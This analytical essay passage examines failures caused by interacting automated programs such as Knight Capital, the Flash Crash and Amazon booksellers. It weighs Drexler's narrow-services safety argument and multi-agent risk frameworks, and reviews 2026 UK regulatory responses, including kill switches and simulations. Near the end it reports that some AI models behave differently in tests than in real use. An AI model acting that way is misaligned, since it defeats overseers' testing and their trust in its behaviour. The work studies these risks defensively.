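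But engineers can also make a system simpler or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. Spreading a large sale over five hours similarly gives a market more time to respond. Some protections work even when nobody has predicted the cause of a failure. Lifeboats do this on a ship, and a firm-wide limit on positions would have done it at Knight.

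Other critics question the theory itself. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its main concepts poorly, seems wrong in some crucial respects and offers little guidance for policy. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the problem that a system's good record can't disprove the theory, because an accident could still happen later. Near-misses don't settle the matter either, since they can suggest working safeguards or luck. The two characteristics are still useful as a list of things to reduce, even if the claim that accidents are inevitable is too strong or impossible to test.

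Leveson's view that an accident shows the design failed to control a hazard also has critics. *safe by design* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts it with the view of many resilience engineers that design alone can't make a system safe. The cases partly support these engineers. Amazon's engineers ended a series of connection errors by turning off an automatic safeguard that was removing working machines. But Knight's staff also improvised, and they made their problem worse by removing the new code from seven working servers.

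When programs are deployed independently, it may also be unclear who should design safeguards for the whole system. AWS could repair its planner and enactors together. Amazon's marketplace could set price limits for both booksellers, although it had designed neither seller's program. In the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini, but the NYSE could slow trading in a share only on its own venue.

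## What the cases suggest for ecosystems of narrow AI

Who looks after the whole system also matters for advanced AI. Some researchers hope to get the benefits of advanced AI from many systems that each do a bounded job, rather than from one general agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out a detailed version of this proposal and a safety argument for it.

### Many services instead of one general agent

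Drexler thinks AI can do the work people need without anyone creating an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself, pursues its own goals and becomes too powerful to control. Developers already build broad AI systems from narrower parts. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, has separate components for vision, planning and understanding speech. As AI does more of AI development, developers could produce a new service for almost any task, eventually at a level far above human ability. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. Some services would be agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

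Drexler's safety argument starts from the observation that making a system very good at one thing usually makes it worse at others. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program can't plan a car's route, because any computing power it spent on routes would be wasted. He concludes that stronger optimisation can make an AI system safer, but only if its task is limited in space, time and scope, and its developers penalise both the use of computing resources and unwanted side effects.

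Building from components also gives people more control. They can test each part separately, reuse parts that have worked well and restrict the information each one receives. One service can also check another's work, for instance by looking for faults in a proposed design.

Drexler expects "perverse interactions" between services to be routine, but thinks developers would learn from experience which combinations to avoid. He argues that this would be easier than confining an AGI that can rewrite itself and might work against its developers. He also warns that services that influence each other might together start to behave like an agent, and calls for more research on how to prevent this.

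### What the cases support

The recorded failures fit part of this argument. None of the programs pursued a goal of its own. Waddell & Reed's program stopped once it had sold its 75,000 contracts, and the DNS automation did not resist when Amazon's engineers turned it off. Each program could also do only a few kinds of harm. A bookseller's program could price a book at $23.7 million, but it couldn't take money from anyone's bank account.

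This is modest support, because most of these programs were far too simple to do anything else. A rule that multiplies a price by 0.9983 won't develop its own goals, whether or not Drexler is right about advanced AI. Language-model agents are a better test, since the model behind a trading agent could do many other things, but the news about them is less reassuring. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups.

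The cases are clearer evidence against the simpler idea that a system made of bounded parts must itself be bounded. The kinds of action stayed within bounds, but the amounts often didn't. A reader might take this idea from Drexler, but he never draws that conclusion, and his warning about perverse interactions suggests the opposite. The cases also help show which of his safeguards would work between programs with different owners.

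### Side effects too small to count

Suppose a developer follows Drexler's advice and penalizes a trading agent for any price fall it causes. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, one agent selling its 300 shares lowered the price of a $100 share by only about 12 cents. An agent that expected to lose $1 a share by waiting would still sell, even if the penalty were five times the fall it caused. Yet 400 such agents, nearly all reacting to the same false report, lowered the price by almost 10%. To account for the combined price fall, each agent would need to know how many others were about to sell.

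In other cases the side effect is the source of the profit. A pricing program that learns to keep prices high is doing its bounded task well, and a better program might keep them even higher. The developer could count customers' losses as a cost, but the shop paying for the program has no reason to ask for that. Drexler acknowledges this kind of conflict when he writes that "one person's service may be another person's threat". Optimisation can narrow what a program does without determining whose interests the task serves.

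He also argues that people can prevent collusion between AI systems, in part by using fixed functions, which can't negotiate or adapt to another system's purpose. This is a good safeguard against conspiracy, but it doesn't prevent feedback loops like the one between the booksellers, who both used fixed rules. A fixed rule can also raise prices less dramatically. For example, when a fast online seller automatically follows a slower rival's price, the rival learns not to undercut it.

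Most of Drexler's examples involve a developer who combines components into one product and can therefore test the product as well as the components. The two booksellers each controlled only their own pricing algorithm, so neither could test how the two would interact. Drexler's safety argument is therefore much stronger for services inside one product than for services that different companies release into the same market.

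Drexler's view that AI systems must be diverse to check each other is also in tension with his expectation that centralised learning will dominate because it is so much cheaper. If a company pools what its self-driving cars experience, a fleet of 100,000 cars can gather 100,000 hours of driving in one hour, and the training costs are spread across the whole fleet. All those cars then have the same training, so they are likely to share its mistakes. A city could still have several competing fleets, but the number of independent systems would be the number of fleets, not the number of cars.

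### From market failures to multi-agent risks

Several research groups have tried to list what could go wrong when AI systems interact. Darius and colleagues worked from two imagined scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a social welfare system. Three of the patterns they describe in the grid are familiar from financial markets and online shops:

- trading agents that herd and make prices volatile
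- agents that keep energy prices high without an explicit agreement
- different kinds of agents whose interactions produce chaotic prices

In another pattern, agents develop their own ways of communicating. None of the recorded failures involved this; the programs affected each other only through prices, pages or records. Nor did any involve something like the "implicit social scoring" in the welfare scenario.

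Harm from these systems can be sudden or slow. A mistake in an AI-controlled grid could black out a whole region in a moment, whereas recommendation algorithms on social media may increase polarisation over years. Flash crashes are a sudden harm, and higher petrol prices are a slow one. Circuit breakers don't protect against slow harm because there is no sudden change to trigger them.

Darius and colleagues consider *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), the closest study to their own. It explores a wide range of risks and the conditions behind them. The two studies overlap considerably, but Darius and colleagues drew on earlier work, including this study, and generalised many of its risks, so the overlap isn't independent confirmation. Lists of risks like these help researchers decide what to test, but they don't show how likely each risk is.

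*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the question of who could do something about a failure. The framework, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government's industry department, sorts groups of interacting agents into three tiers by how much common governance they have. With singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. With federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody is in charge of.

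The framework covers only agents built on language models, and Reid and colleagues don't claim that it applies to narrower programs. Its tiers fit the older cases well all the same:

| Tier | Cases that fit | Who could change the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Knight's router, Amazon's DNS programs | The company that owned the programs |
| Federated governance | E-mini traders in Chicago, sellers on Amazon, Wikipedia's bots | The exchange, the marketplace, Wikipedia's administrators |
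| Open environments | Traders spread across separate crypto exchanges come closest | Nobody on their own |

With each step down the table, a program's owner can control less of what happens. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach, and that voluntary coalitions can't close some of the remaining gaps either. Making each program narrower doesn't help with this, because a simpler program still interacts with other people's programs. It would be sensible for anyone releasing a narrow AI service to ask which tier it will operate in before asking how capable it is.

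The framework doesn't directly analyse agents that belong to private individuals and deal with each other. It treats them as background for organisations' agents, so it only partly covers the trading agents that brokers now offer to millions of customers. Each customer decides what to tell their agent, but only the broker can see all its customers' orders, and it can't see orders from other firms' customers.

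### How far the comparison goes

Flash crashes may be a poor guide to AI in general, because electronic markets are unusually fast and tightly coupled. A hospital's appointment program and its supplier's delivery program might take days to affect each other, so people would have time to notice a problem.

But time helps only if somebody is watching both programs. Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for two and a half years on a website that anyone could read. Agents can also make a slow environment faster. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, is concerned that widespread use of autonomous systems could make deposits move faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

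Banking used to be slower than share trading partly because customers took time to act, and AI agents could remove that delay. In an example with invented numbers, a bank has 100,000 customers with £10,000 each and can pay out £200 million a day without selling assets at a loss. A worrying report persuades 30% of the customers to move their money, £300 million in all. If they do this evenly over five days, the bank pays out £60 million a day, well within its limit. If their agents all read the report and move the money that afternoon, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, even though each agent has moved only its own customer's money, as instructed.

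A second doubt is that most of the crashes reversed within minutes or hours. This is true of stock and futures prices because a share has a value apart from its latest price. Anyone who believes it is worth $40 can profit by buying it at $20, and that buying pushes the price back up. Few other environments reward people so directly for correcting an error. Nobody could make money by refilling Amazon's empty DNS record, and it stayed empty until engineers repaired it. Some actions can't be reversed at all, such as shipping a parcel that a customer bought for a penny. Even in markets, losses can remain after prices recover, as Knight's did.

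Language models can also read context, which the older programs could not. A model would probably recognise that a used biology textbook doesn't cost millions of dollars, and in Wang and Saxena's tests one model held on to its shares in nearly every case involving two famous hoaxes. This ability should prevent some absurd outcomes, but it helps less when the result looks normal, such as a price that is 15% too high.

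The prompt also often lacks the most important context, which is what other people's agents are about to do. During the Flash Crash, many experienced traders looked at the context and stopped trading because they couldn't tell whether the prices were real. Reid and colleagues note that language models also invent answers, lose track of long tasks, often misstate their confidence and react to small changes in the wording of a prompt. An owner who needs a price to stay below $200 should still set a hard limit.

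The evidence is mixed on whether varied agents dampen shocks, as one might expect if some buy while others sell. Agents with different information or different timetables made simulated markets calmer, but using models from three companies barely helped when all the agents read the same false report. In practice, agents may also vary less than one would expect from the number of owners. The Bank of England warns that AI is creating deeper connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. Even without AI, a faulty update from one software supplier, CrowdStrike, caused widespread disruption in 2024.

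A more basic problem with the comparison is that researchers investigate failures and not uneventful days. Nobody has counted the times a price limit stopped a spiral. The cases are strong evidence that working programs can cause harm together, but we can't use them to estimate how often this will happen in a hospital, a warehouse or a power grid. Better evidence would have to include near misses as well as failures.

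### What financial authorities have decided

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in October 2026 that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under the rules that already cover major incidents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The near-miss reports should reveal some cases where a safeguard worked. But a firm can report only what it sees, and neither bookseller would have known that its pricing was in a feedback loop with the other's. The regulator may have to compare reports from several firms to find a shared cause.

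The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI yet. The Bank of England has sounded readier to consider new rules. In April it rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was testing whether herding by AI could amplify a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that regulatory frameworks hadn't been designed with autonomous agents in mind, and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) read this as a possible shift towards AI-specific rules, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing ones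 were enough.

The speech announced no new rules for trading agents. Breeden said that trading firms still seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She described three questions the Bank is exploring through simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The simulations, known as Project Logos, use AI agents as portfolio managers. The questions are whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

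The second idea runs into a problem of incentives. Suppose two funds each want to sell a large holding of the same share. The table shows the average price each one gets, with invented numbers:

| | Fund B's agent sells slowly | Fund B's agent sells quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund A's agent sells slowly** | A gets $98, B gets $98 | A gets $93, B gets $99 |
| **Fund A's agent sells quickly** | A gets $99, B gets $93 | A gets $95, B gets $95 |

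Funds A and B each get more by selling quickly, whatever the other does. So both end up with $95, when both could have had $98 by selling slowly. If only one owner tells its agent to sell slowly for the sake of the market, that fund gets $93. Drexler points out that rational agents can end up with one outcome when another would have been better for all of them. He uses this to argue that a group of AI services won't automatically merge into a single agent. It is also a reason why public policy aims would probably have to be compulsory for every agent in the market.

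A market-wide kill switch would avoid this problem, since it would apply to everyone, but it is hard to decide what should trigger it. Breeden spoke of faulty models, yet in most of the cases the programs weren't faulty, so a switch triggered only by evidence of a fault might never operate. One triggered by prices or volumes would be more dependable but would share the weaknesses of existing trading pauses, which can come too late in a gradual fall, hold prices down during a recovery or encourage people to sell before trading stops.

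Breeden also suggested that central banks might build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation of how its participants interact. The booksellers lacked this kind of test, in which the other programs react. A realistic simulation would need to include the agents that firms actually use, with their private instructions. Even that might not be enough, because some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, as Breeden acknowledged.

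In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee accepts that AI agents could amplify market stress even if each one works as intended. According to a German summary, HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, the committee also describes reliable behaviour by autonomous models as a central challenge. Both concerns are reasonable, but they need different remedies. More reliable models would have helped in a case like Knight's, but they would not have prevented the $23.7 million book price, which two reliable pricing rules produced together.

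The committee considers the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions to be limited for now. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, firms described how much independence they give their agents:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
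| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

These figures cover only the firms that answered the full survey. They also count firms rather than agents or trades, so they are little help in estimating how many agents might sell the same share on the same afternoon. The committee wants safeguards to develop alongside any increase in the agents' authority and independence.

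The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and financial regulators from the major economies, opened a consultation on responsible AI adoption on 10 June. Its 12 practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Such measures mostly improve how individual institutions operate. They would have helped Knight, which lacked several of them, but it is harder to see how they would stop well-run firms from all selling at once.

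By late November 2026, the measures had reached different stages:

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Reporting of significant AI failures and near-misses in the UK | Confirmed by the FCA |
| The FSB's practices for firms that adopt AI | Consultation opened in June |
| Simulations of herding by AI agents | Under way |
| Public policy aims in agents' objectives | Under study |
| A market-wide limit or kill switch for AI trading | Under study |
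| New powers over AI for the FCA | Not requested so far |

Several of these measures would work better if regulators knew which orders came from AI agents. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The committee raised the issue mainly because somebody has to be liable when an agent makes a mistake. Records of these details would also let an exchange pause a group of agents that were all selling and let other traders continue. Without them, an exchange would have to stop everyone, including the buyers whose return ended the falls in 2010 and 2015.
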